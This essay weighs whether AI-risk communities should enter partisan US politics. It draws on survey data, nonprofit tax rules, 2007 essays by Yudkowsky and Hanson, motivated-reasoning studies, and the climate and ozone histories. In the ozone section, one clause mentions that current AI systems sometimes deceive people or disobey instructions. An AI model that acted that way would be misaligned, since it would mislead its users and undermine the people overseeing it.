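# Whether Existential-Risk Communities Should Engage in Mainstream Political Conflict

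## The communities, the kinds of political action, and what is disputed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are familiar candidates, but many people who work on such risks now worry most about advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the organized work on AI risk comes from three overlapping communities: effective altruism, the rationalist community and the AI safety movement. Their members disagree about how far to enter politics. Some want to back political candidates or side with a party, and some want to speak out on the state of American democracy. Others would rather talk only about the risk itself. The debate centers on the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and much of the money.

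### Three overlapping communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Much of its money goes to causes unrelated to AI. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective programs to save and improve lives, committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Most of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011.

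The rationalist community gathers around the forum LessWrong and related blogs, where much early writing on AI risk appeared. It has no membership list, so its size depends on whom one counts. An unofficial LessWrong census drew only 279 responses in 2024, while *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports close to 6,000 responses from readers of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* treats those readers as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community, though many of them may have no other involvement in it.

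The AI safety movement is a small group of researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that it had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Technical researchers had grown from 300 to 600, and people in non-technical work from 100 to 500. The count started from a list of known organizations, and a reader soon pointed out some it had missed, so the true number was probably higher.

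Funding links the three. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving granted about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders it lists, and expects Coefficient to grant about $1 billion in 2026. These figures are best guesses and count some of the money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, also on the list, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Because the field relies so heavily on a few donors, it takes on some of their political reputation, whether or not its researchers share their politics.

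The overlap in people is looser. In the LessWrong census, 26% of respondents counted themselves as effective altruists, 31% answered "sorta", and 43% said no. About half identified at least partly with AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

The best evidence on effective altruists' political leanings comes from the regular EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. Of the 2,078 people who took part in 2024, 70% placed themselves on the left or center-left and 12% in the center. Another 7% chose "libertarian", and 4.5% leaned right. Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement, because its true composition is unknown. The left had also moderated a little. Among respondents the surveyors could track from 2022, 27% of those who chose "left" that year chose "center left" in 2024.

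The LessWrong census used different labels, so its figures are not exactly comparable, but libertarians clearly made up a larger share of its respondents. About 36% called themselves liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat and 5% conservative.

Conservatives are scarce in both samples. A movement with that make-up can drift toward one party without anyone deciding that it should, and few of its members have first-hand experience of the other party. The drift may also reinforce itself if people who feel out of place leave. Between 2022 and 2024, the EA Survey lost track of 67 of the 79 respondents who had placed themselves right of center, about 85%, compared with roughly three quarters of those in the center or to its left. This is only weak evidence of such a pattern, because the right-of-center group was small and the survey lost track of so many people of every political leaning.

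### Four kinds of political action

"Getting involved in politics" can mean at least four different activities, and people who quarrel over it often have different ones in mind.

Issue advocacy means pressing for particular laws or policies without supporting a party or candidate. The Effective Altruism Foundation did this in Switzerland with a ballot initiative to increase public aid money for effective charities. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists liability laws, certification of data centers and off-switches among Tallinn's funding priorities on AI. A legislator of any party could sponsor a bill on any of these.

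Electoral work means donating to candidates, campaigning for them or opposing them. Moskovitz and Tuna, acting as private citizens, spent large sums trying to defeat Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020. The wider movement was wary of following them. When a member posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about efforts to help Democrats in the 2020 election, readers downvoted the post almost to zero within twelve hours and the writer withdrew it.

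An alliance with a party or faction goes further, because the group's prospects then depend on how one side does across many elections and issues. The National Rifle Association has worked with the Republican Party in this way for decades. Gun owners gained dependable support from Republicans, but Democrats became much less willing to listen to them.

Another kind of political action is public comment on unrelated disputes, especially culture-war disputes. These are public conflicts over identity and values, such as race, sex or immigration, on which opinion divides largely by party. In 2015, for example, Scott Alexander published a long essay criticizing how some feminist writers had treated shy, awkward men in technology. The essay had nothing to do with AI, but Alexander was one of the best-known writers in a community that outsiders associate with AI risk.

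These activities have different drawbacks and uses, so each needs to be judged separately. A researcher who wants a law making AI developers liable for catastrophic accidents will need votes from both parties, and she may spend months briefing legislators and testifying at hearings. She may also refuse to comment publicly on abortion, because a post from her would not change abortion law and could lose her a vote on the liability bill. She can consistently favor issue advocacy and reject comment on unrelated disputes. Communities can also do electoral work without forming an alliance, by backing whichever candidate is sounder on AI, a Republican in one district and a Democrat in the next.

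In the hard cases, people disagree about whether a political issue is "unrelated" to existential risk. One example is democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks on those in power. Some people see it as a partisan talking point that an AI safety group should leave alone, while others see it as part of the problem because powerful AI in the hands of an unchecked government is one of the catastrophes they fear. The second view has some support among effective altruists. When Rethink Priorities asked survey respondents which further causes the movement should prioritize, safeguarding democracy and preventing authoritarianism was one of the two most common specific answers, alongside better decision-making and institutional reform.

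### What US law allows

American tax law already separates some of these activities, and how far a tax-exempt group may go depends on which kind of group it is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains. Many nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3), which pay no income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. In return, they must stay out of elections. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes this ban as absolute. A charity may not give to a campaign or issue a written or spoken statement for or against a candidate. If it does, it risks losing its tax exemption and paying special taxes.

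A charity may still educate voters, encourage people to register, argue for policies in a nonpartisan way and lobby legislators, as WeConservePA's *Elections and 501(c)(3) Organizations* points out. The ban does not cover culture-war disputes either. A charity for AI safety could legally publish its views on immigration if the statement did not amount to support for a candidate, so whether to do so is a question of strategy.

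Charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Most can choose to have the IRS measure it by money spent, under a formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and 15% of the next $500,000, so one that spends $800,000 a year may spend $145,000 on lobbying. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which is 1% of a $100 million budget. Churches and private foundations cannot use the formula. For a charity that does not choose it, the IRS considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the group's activities, looking at staff and volunteer hours as well as spending. The cap matters to a movement with this much money because donors could multiply their gifts to a charity many times over and barely change what it may spend on lobbying.

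According to Cullinane Law's *Nonprofits and political campaign activities*, many charities that want to lobby beyond the limit create a separate "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4). This organization may lobby for its cause without a fixed limit, and it may support or oppose candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors. Both the AI industry and its critics used super PACs in the 2026 midterms.

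All these rules apply to organizations. A charity's employees keep their own political rights and may even run for office if they keep the campaign out of the workplace, as Cullinane Law notes. But a congressional aide who reads a researcher's posts may not distinguish as carefully between the researcher and the employer.

### What the two sides argue

Two ideas recur throughout the dispute. Short timelines are the belief that AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive within a few years. Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing one gives up by spending time, money or credibility on something else. Suppose a student spends Tuesday evening at a residents' meeting about parking. If her exam is three months away, she loses very little because she can study another night. If the exam is on Thursday morning, the meeting takes one of her two remaining evenings, so its opportunity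 cost is higher. People with short timelines believe that little time remains for AI safety work, and some of them conclude that politics would now take too much away from it.

Effective altruists also apply two tests they use to choose causes. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives, and tractability is how far extra effort would help. American elections score poorly on neglectedness because the parties and their donors already spend billions of dollars on them. Their tractability is more debatable, because very few votes can decide a close race, but nobody knows in advance which race will be close.

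Those who want to keep the work out of partisan conflict argue as follows:

- If AI risk becomes one party's cause, the other party will come to oppose action on it, through polarization, the process by which opinion on a question comes to follow party membership.
- Party loyalty makes people reason badly, a worry that LessWrong turned into a norm against needless political examples.
- Elections already absorb so much money and attention that a small movement can add little.
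- Members who dislike a group's politics leave, which makes the group more one-sided and drives out more of them.
- A government can shut out, or punish, the people who campaigned against it.
- If little time remains, the months that go into politics come out of safety research and narrower policy work.

Those who want more engagement answer with arguments of their own:

- AI companies will not accept costly limits unless a law compels them, and passing laws takes political power.
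- Whoever governs when powerful AI arrives may decide how it turns out.
- People who never discuss politics openly end up with a poor understanding of the US government, perhaps the most important actor of all.
- Silence is also a choice, and it tends to favor whoever is already in power.
- Some of the most successful movements in history, such as the campaigns for civil rights and against apartheid, were political through and through.
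- Even a slim chance of changing a very large outcome can be worth more than a safe bet on a small one.

Many people accept something from both lists. A common compromise is for most organizations, and most of their staff, to stay strictly nonpartisan while a few individuals and separate groups do electoral work in their own names.

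## The 2007 advice to avoid partisan examples and crowded policy fights

Much of the reluctance to enter politics goes back to two short essays published in 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky's February essay is about how to teach and discuss clear thinking, and Hanson's May essay is about how one person can improve government policy. Readers who worked on AI risk took up both pieces of advice, although neither essay was about that subject.

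### Yudkowsky's advice on examples

Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) claims that people evolved to treat politics as a matter of life and death, because early humans on the wrong side of an argument might not have survived it. People still react this way, he argues, when they debate the minimum wage. He treats the evolutionary claim as obvious and offers no evidence for it. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on it, though, because people also have present-day reasons to defend their side, such as keeping their friends.

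Yudkowsky then compares arguments to soldiers. Someone who has picked a side feels obliged to back every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like stabbing an ally in the back. A statistician who favors a higher minimum wage might keep quiet about the flaws in a sloppy study that supports her view, though she would point them out at work. He thinks this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their own field.

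Yudkowsky's main example is a standard problem from AI courses: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon is both, so is Nixon a pacifist? The problem teaches nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive. A teacher could instead ask whether a man drives to work if his neighbors usually do and the members of his cycling club usually don't. Yudkowsky suspects that whoever chose Nixon wanted a dig at Republicans. The example distracts students from the logic and may make Republican students feel unwelcome in the field.

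The advice is narrow. People making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, and if the point is itself political, they can use a historical example such as Louis XVI. Yudkowsky says he is not asking anyone to be apolitical. A writer whose subject is a campaign to ban evolution from schools should discuss it, but without blaming the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who think a few rogues are responsible. By this standard, an AI researcher can testify for an AI bill but should not enliven a technical talk with a joke about the president.

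Yudkowsky goes further in one sentence, calling politics a terrible domain in which to learn or discuss rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational". Few groups would claim to meet that condition, so a reader could easily take the essay as a case for avoiding politics altogether.

### From advice to taboo

Many readers did take it that way. In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (January 2012), the LessWrong user thomblake complained of "unintentional creep". He pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked people to keep politics out of discussions of other things, but users now cited him against political discussion of any kind. He proposed relaxing the norm and giving politics its own thread. One commenter added that a vocal group treated feminism, the purpose of juries, and even democracy versus authoritarianism as off limits.

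Several replies to thomblake defended the taboo. One predicted that users would label each other Blue or Green, Yudkowsky's names for two rival camps, and vote on each other's comments along those lines across the site. Another worried that newcomers from the minority camp would glance at the political threads and leave, so the majority's mistakes would go unchallenged. A member of the Melbourne meetup reported that talking politics there had done more harm than good. None of this is strong evidence, though the EA Survey weakly suggests that people in a political minority do leave.

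In the same thread, a commenter argued that backing a bad argument can be sensible in politics. The commenter imagined a crowd that is about to throw heretics to the lions but hesitates because some birds look like an omen from Jupiter. A skeptic who wants to save the heretics, the commenter said, should agree and add that eagles carry the most urgent omens. Another user answered that people who defend their allies' false claims for tactical reasons may come to believe them. An AI safety group that allied with opponents of data centers would be tempted to defend a false claim when an ally exaggerated the centers' water use.

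The phrase also spread beyond LessWrong. In September 2012 a user posted *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, about a newspaper column by Gene Healy. Healy quoted Yudkowsky to support a general claim that politics makes people worse, and compared picking a political team to gorging on sugar and fat.

The EA Forum adopted a milder rule. Its moderators allowed political posts but kept some kinds off the homepage during a US presidential campaign. *Politics and the EA Forum* called this a double standard, arguing that posts about a dispute involving one small organization, Nonlinear, had received full prominence even though the presidential candidates' positions mattered far more to the movement's goals. One user agreed that this was inconsistent but wanted the forum to hide the community drama as well.

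People still cite the 2007 essay. In January 2026, it came up in a LessWrong discussion of whether Donald Trump's use of executive power was unusual.

### Does politics impair reasoning?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) reported the best-known experiment on this question in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. In spring 2013, they gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results showed. Some participants saw a skin cream trial, while others saw a comparison of crime in cities that had and had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

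The results came as a table of four numbers. Suppose that 200 patients who used a cream got better and 100 got worse, while among patients who didn't use it, 100 got better and 20 got worse. A hasty reader would notice the 200 and conclude that the cream works. But only two thirds of the patients who used it improved, compared with five sixths of those who didn't, so the cream probably did harm. Kahan and colleagues used the same four numbers in every version and swapped the labels, so that the correct answer pleased liberals in one gun-ban version and conservatives in the other.

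Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. The researchers also measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and readiness to use it. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun-ban table correctly. Political outlook made no meaningful difference to the answers about skin cream. On the gun ban, people did much better when the right answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and 25 among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people were using their skill selectively, looking past the hasty reading to find the right answer only when they disliked the result it gave.

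This would be bad news for a community of programmers and mathematicians, because the abilities it prizes would make its members more partisan. But later studies have mostly failed to find that numerate people are more biased. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration, reported a motivated-numeracy effect but no greater polarization among the highly numerate. The original team defended its result. A 2017 post on the blog of the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, questioned whether one early failure was a fair replication, and the team also blamed small, unrepresentative samples.

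Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had accepted as representative, and reused the original numbers on five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics, and the partisan gap was about as wide among them as among everyone else. On gun control alone, the pattern seemed to reverse, though this could be chance: the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half.

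Some of the 9.3 points might come from what people already believed about the facts rather than from loyalty to a side. But about 8 points remained after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for those beliefs.

Political loyalty distorts how people read evidence, but the effect is modest, far weaker than the phrase "slogan-chanting zombies" in Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Being good with numbers makes people more accurate overall but doesn't clearly make them less partisan. A rationalist who scores well on logic puzzles will probably favor her own side about as much as her neighbors favor theirs.

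The distortion may be larger when the evidence is hard to interpret, and evidence about AI risk is rarely simple. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's bias dropped significantly once they saw a simpler version of the problem.

The experiments provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's advice, which concerned stray political examples in lessons about something else. Stagnaro and colleagues had no nonpolitical table for comparison, and their participants answered online in about eleven minutes with no allies watching. The pressure to agree with allies is probably stronger in ordinary life. Kahan and colleagues point out that a mistaken belief about climate change does an individual almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues can lose her their trust or even her job.

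Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions come to signal group membership. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, and on questions like that most people come to believe roughly what the evidence supports. If views on AI risk came to signal party membership, millions of people who have never heard of LessWrong would get worse at judging the evidence, which matters more for AI safety than whether political talk spoils an online forum.

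### Pulling the rope sideways

Hanson's *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007) gives a different reason to stay out of party fights, which is that one more person in them achieves very little. Hanson pictures all possible government policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. The overall tax rate is one dimension, and the length of a patent might be another. Current policy is a point in this space, and a reform moves that point in some direction.

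Political conflict involves only a few of these dimensions. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who explained 85% of the variation in congressional votes with a single line that split members into two clumps. He thinks this reflects how people form coalitions, and that many of the neglected dimensions matter greatly for human welfare.

Hanson compares a contested policy dimension to a tug-of-war, with crowds already pulling at both ends of the rope. A newcomer can barely move it, and she has little reason to think she knows better than everyone else which way it should go. Hanson therefore recommends pulling the rope sideways. A sideways reform can be as large as one likes, as long as it doesn't move policy along the contested dimension. Few people bother to resist because neither side loses ground. Some good reforms of this kind are probably still available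 because few people have thought about them.

Property tax is a good example. Most American cities tax land and buildings at the same rate, but several in Pennsylvania have taxed land more heavily. A city that charges 1% on $4 billion of land and $6 billion of buildings collects $100 million. The usual fight is over whether 1% is too high or too low. A sideways reformer would propose 1.75% on land and 0.5% on buildings, which would still raise $100 million but halve the tax on putting up new housing. Hanson's own tax example also keeps the share paid by the rich constant, so the city might need rebates if the new rates changed that share.

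A reform that falls outside the dispute between the parties can still cost some people a lot of money. Under the plan, the owner of a downtown parking lot with no building on it and land worth $2 million would pay $35,000 a year in tax instead of $20,000. He will call his council member, while the tenants who would gain from new housing may never hear of the plan. If the losers are few and well organized, they can start a new political fight over the reform or make it a partisan issue by calling it a tax hike.

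AI rules are especially exposed to this. Hanson lists more versus less regulation as one of the contested dimensions, and warns that most readers will project any proposal onto such dimensions. Many people will see a law requiring developers to test their models before release as more regulation, whatever its sponsor intended. The developers who would pay for the tests can also afford to fight the law, as fossil-fuel companies fought climate rules. Public funding for research on how to test AI models would be easier to keep out of partisan politics because it costs the companies nothing, but it would also restrain them less.

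A sideways reformer needs allies even when nobody opposes the reform. The economist Arnold Kling, replying on Econlib in May 2007, noted that people use familiar political positions as cues about whom to trust, so someone who gives no such cues will look like a freak to both sides. Hanson had conceded part of this, admitting that sideways proposals struggle to win support or attention. He meant his advice for people with a secure position and a relevant audience, and few small advocacy groups have either.

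Another economist, Bryan Caplan, preferred to pull along the rope, and Hanson's *Caplan Pulls Along Ropes* quotes his reasons. Caplan's example was Sylvia Hewlett's book *Creating a Life*, which angered feminists and sold only 13,000 copies despite heavy media coverage. Hewlett had offended her own side, and because she had also mocked "conservative ideologues", nobody on the other side defended her. Caplan concluded that authors should stay friendly with their enemies' enemies.

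Hanson replied that readers should then trust Caplan less, since he might be leaving out anything that would annoy his allies. Caplan answered that his natural allies were economists, and he had deliberately but politely challenged them on several points. Hanson was not satisfied and asked whether Caplan ever challenged libertarians.

Caplan's evidence is one book, and a book can sell well without changing policy. Still, allies help spread a message while also giving listeners a reason to discount it. An AI safety group that mainly wants to stir up public pressure may accept that trade-off. A group that advises legislators of both parties on technical questions has more to lose, because they consult it only as long as they believe it would tell them things its allies dislike.

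### A blind spot about power

By 2021 some people inside the AI safety movement thought that avoiding politics had left it ignorant about power. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued this in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). He counted 32 LessWrong posts that cited Yudkowsky's essay and had scores of at least 32. Critch acknowledged that Yudkowsky had never told anyone to stop thinking about politics, but thought the essay might have had that effect. Readers who doubt they can stay sane about politics may avoid the subject and never get better at it, and eventually the community fills up with people who dislike political argument.

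Critch also wrote that early writers on AI risk had deliberately avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, because they feared the question would set companies and governments against each other. By 2021 companies and governments were clearly interested in AI anyway, and Critch saw nothing left to gain by avoiding the question.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Critch that studying conflict is different from trying to change who holds power. He thought the movement already studied conflict plenty. He roughly estimated that 10–20% of the work in the EA and rationalist communities dealt with situations involving several AI systems, compared with less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020. The movement did make few attempts to shift power. Christiano avoided them by choice because he preferred changes that leave everyone better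 off, which is close to Hanson's advice to pull sideways.

Critch answered that the movement had to keep up with the skilled operators who would decide how the world used AI, so the average AI researcher was the wrong comparison. He thought the movement mostly looked down on these operators, and that people who find power struggles distasteful tend to stop thinking about them.

Neither man had much data. Critch labeled large parts of his post as speculation or personal experience, and his most concrete evidence was that at least five people he respected found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or coworkers disagreed with them. But Critch's worry counts against Hanson's strategy as well as Yudkowsky's norm. A reformer can't tell whether a proposal is sideways without knowing which companies would lose money from it and which committee chairs listen to those companies, and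 people who have spent years avoiding politics are unlikely to know either.

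## Climate change: how a scientific warning became a party issue

People who want to keep AI safety out of partisan conflict cite climate change more often than any other case. Scientists warned of a danger to everyone, politicians of both parties took up the issue, and within about twenty years Americans' beliefs about it were strongly tied to how they voted. The lesson for AI depends on what caused the split, and some popular explanations fit the record better than others.

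### The American record

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. That summer George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter it with "the White House effect". Four years later he signed the United Nations climate treaty, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. In 1997 senators from both parties voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that spared developing countries from emission limits or seriously harmed the US economy. In polls from the late 1990s, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun.

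In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human pollution more than natural changes for rising temperatures, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* By March 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%, and the gap between the parties had grown from 20 points to 62.

In Gallup's polling, the partisan gap in worry about warming has widened mostly because Democrats became more worried. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about warming. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%. Democrats account for 20 points of the 24-point increase in the gap. Independents also became more worried, rising from 29% to 45%. Republican worry was already so low that it had little room to fall, though it still reached a new low of 6% in 2026.

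The parties are nearly as far apart on what the government should do. In a Pew survey from March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal climate policy, as Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports. Pew has asked about this for a decade, and the gap has never been below 51 points.

### What pushed the parties apart

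Few voters read climate reports. Most rely on politicians they already trust, so a split among leaders can spread to people who have never thought much about the subject. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*, which discusses a report by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, attributes the widening gap between Democrats and Republicans to each group following its own party's officials.

The timing fits fairly well. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, was the best-known voice on warming that decade. After his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, Democrats grew even more worried, while most Republicans were unmoved, as Big Think noted at the time. Republican leaders had not yet turned against climate policy as a group. John McCain, the party's candidate in 2008, proposed a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. Once Barack Obama took up the same idea in 2009, most Republicans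 in Congress opposed it.

But leaders also follow voters. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost a primary runoff in 2010 by about 71% to 29%. He had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, so climate was only part of the reason, but other Republicans could see the risk of taking his position on climate. Many liberal and moderate Republicans still prefer candidates who support climate action, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. They have little influence where the primary decides the seat, because primary voters tend to be more committed partisans.

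Companies with money at stake tried to influence both voters and leaders. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight emission limits, and a 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute aimed to convince ordinary citizens that the science was uncertain. This campaign had run for most of a decade before the public divided much by party, so industry money alone does not explain the split. At first the companies had allies in both parties, including coal-state Democrats such as Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who co-wrote the 1997 resolution.

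The funding became more partisan when it moved into Republican primaries. In 2008 Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the oil-refining billionaires Charles and David Koch, began asking politicians to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue. By 2013 more than 400 officeholders had signed, nearly all of them Republicans. A Republican who wanted to back a carbon tax had to expect a well-funded primary challenger.

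Dislike of the proposed remedies is another possible cause, and it has the best experimental support. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) argued that people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. In the paper's main experiment, participants saw a scientific projection of warming and a speech about what the United States could do. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, half got a speech about profiting from green technology, and the others got a similar one about leading the world in restrictive emissions policies. Participants then said whether they believed the projection.

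Among Republicans, 55% accepted it after the speech about technology, but only 22% after the speech about regulation, according to Duke Today (2014). Democrats' answers did not depend on the speech. But the effect isn't limited to Republicans. In another of Campbell and Kay's four studies, supporters of gun control were more skeptical that violent break-ins were common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

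The experiment measured what people said minutes after reading a speech, and the effect may not last. It also doesn't explain when the parties split. In 2001 the main remedy proposed was the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding emission limits, and a small majority of Republicans still accepted that humans were causing warming. Republicans had even championed tradable permits, which the first Bush administration used against acid rain. Two decades later, Republican politicians were calling the same tool "cap-and-tax". Leaders can evidently teach their supporters which remedies to dislike, so aversion to regulation probably strengthened the other causes of the split but didn't start it.

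Other psychological explanations have the same problem. Duke Science & Society lists several that researchers have proposed, including conspiratorial thinking, an individualist worldview and a motive to defend the status quo. Traits like these change slowly, but Republican opinion shifted within about ten years.

People in the AI safety movement find activists' own alliances the most useful explanation for the partisan split over climate, because some of them conclude from it that their movement should stay silent on other causes. Environmental groups did ally themselves with one party. They have endorsed mostly Democrats for decades, and many backed the Green New Deal, a 2019 resolution that combined emission cuts with guaranteed jobs and health care. A Republican who worried about floods but opposed a federal job guarantee had good reason to feel unwelcome.

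The Green New Deal came too late to have caused most of the split, because the gap Pew measured was already above 50 points. The earlier endorsements may have mattered more, but they were partly a response to how politicians voted. As fewer Republicans supported climate bills, environmental groups had fewer Republicans to endorse, and Republican politicians then had less to gain from those groups.

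A movement controls its endorsements and spokespeople, and has some choice over which remedies to propose. An AI safety group could ask a Republican and a Democratic senator to announce a bill together, or propose letting victims of AI accidents sue the developer, which some conservatives would prefer to a new federal agency. But it cannot stop companies from fighting a costly law or decide what a president says on television. Cues from political leaders and industry opposition are the explanations that fit the climate record best, and a movement has the least control over them. More disciplined activists would probably have slowed the partisan split, but were unlikely to prevent it.

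### Why the ozone layer stayed cross-party

The ozone layer is the usual counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone there blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by half. Ronald Reagan, a conservative Republican who generally disliked regulation, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83–0.

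The agreement might not have happened. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought limits for years, and Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and it preferred one international rule to differing national ones. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Consumers had little to give up, because refrigerators worked just as well with other coolants.

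A later attempt to make the issue partisan failed. In 1995, after Republicans took control of the House, one of their leaders, Tom DeLay, introduced a bill to repeal the American phase-out of CFCs. By then manufacturers had invested in the substitutes and did not want to go back, and the bill did not pass. DeLay had given Republicans a cue to change sides, but no industry campaign backed it.

A Senate vote in September 2022 shows the role of industry even more clearly. Some of the substitutes had turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and an amendment to the Montreal Protocol required countries to phase them down, which made it in effect a climate treaty. The Senate approved it 69–27, with 21 Republicans in favor, only weeks after every Republican senator had voted against the Democrats' main climate bill. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made the next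 generation of coolants.

AI resembles the ozone case in a few ways. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, as a handful made CFCs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some of the AI companies' leaders are asking for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A single federal standard might also appeal to companies worried about fifty different state laws.

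The differences are larger. DuPont had another product to sell, but a company that agrees not to train a more powerful model has no harmless substitute that earns as much. Scientists could measure the ozone hole, whereas the argument that AI could cause extinction rests on forecasts about systems that nobody has built, although researchers can show that today's systems sometimes deceive people or disobey instructions. Foreign competition is another difference. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

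The ozone case is therefore a better model for some AI policies than for others. A rule requiring every developer to pay for outside safety tests would add little cost for a company that already does them, and the firms that sell the tests would lobby to keep it. A limit on the most powerful models would hurt all the leading companies and give them no substitute to sell, so it looks much more like limits on coal.

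### What one party can win

Some people in effective altruism think a cause can still succeed after it becomes partisan. An uncontroversial idea may be ignored, while a party that adopts an issue brings money, staff and voters. The party can pass laws when it wins a majority, and when it is out of power it can still block bills or act through the states it governs.

Health care is the clearest recent example. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes. Seven years later, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but their attempt to repeal the law's main parts fell one Senate vote short. By then, millions of people had insurance that they would have lost under the repeal.

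In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill for tradable carbon permits with eight Republican votes. It never came to a vote in the Senate, where opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators want to proceed. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 became law without any Republican votes. Democrats had only 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, but they used reconciliation, which lets tax and spending bills pass with a simple majority. The act offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy and climate programs, much of it through tax credits. Independent modelers expected US emissions to fall to around 40% below their 2005 level by 2030, compared with around 30% without the act.

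Polarization probably helped here. A party with a bare majority gets few chances to pass a large bill and must choose what to put in it. Far more Democratic voters were worried about warming than had been a decade earlier, so Democratic senators had a strong reason to use one of those chances on climate.

In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and their own vice president's deciding vote, to undo much of what Democrats had won. They ended the tax credits for buying electric cars and making homes more efficient, and cut short those for wind and solar power. Most of the new clean-energy factories were in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal all the credits. Nearly all of those still in Congress voted for the cuts anyway. Credits for nuclear, geothermal and grid batteries survived, though with new restrictions. The Trump administration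 has also moved to reverse the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on carbon emissions.

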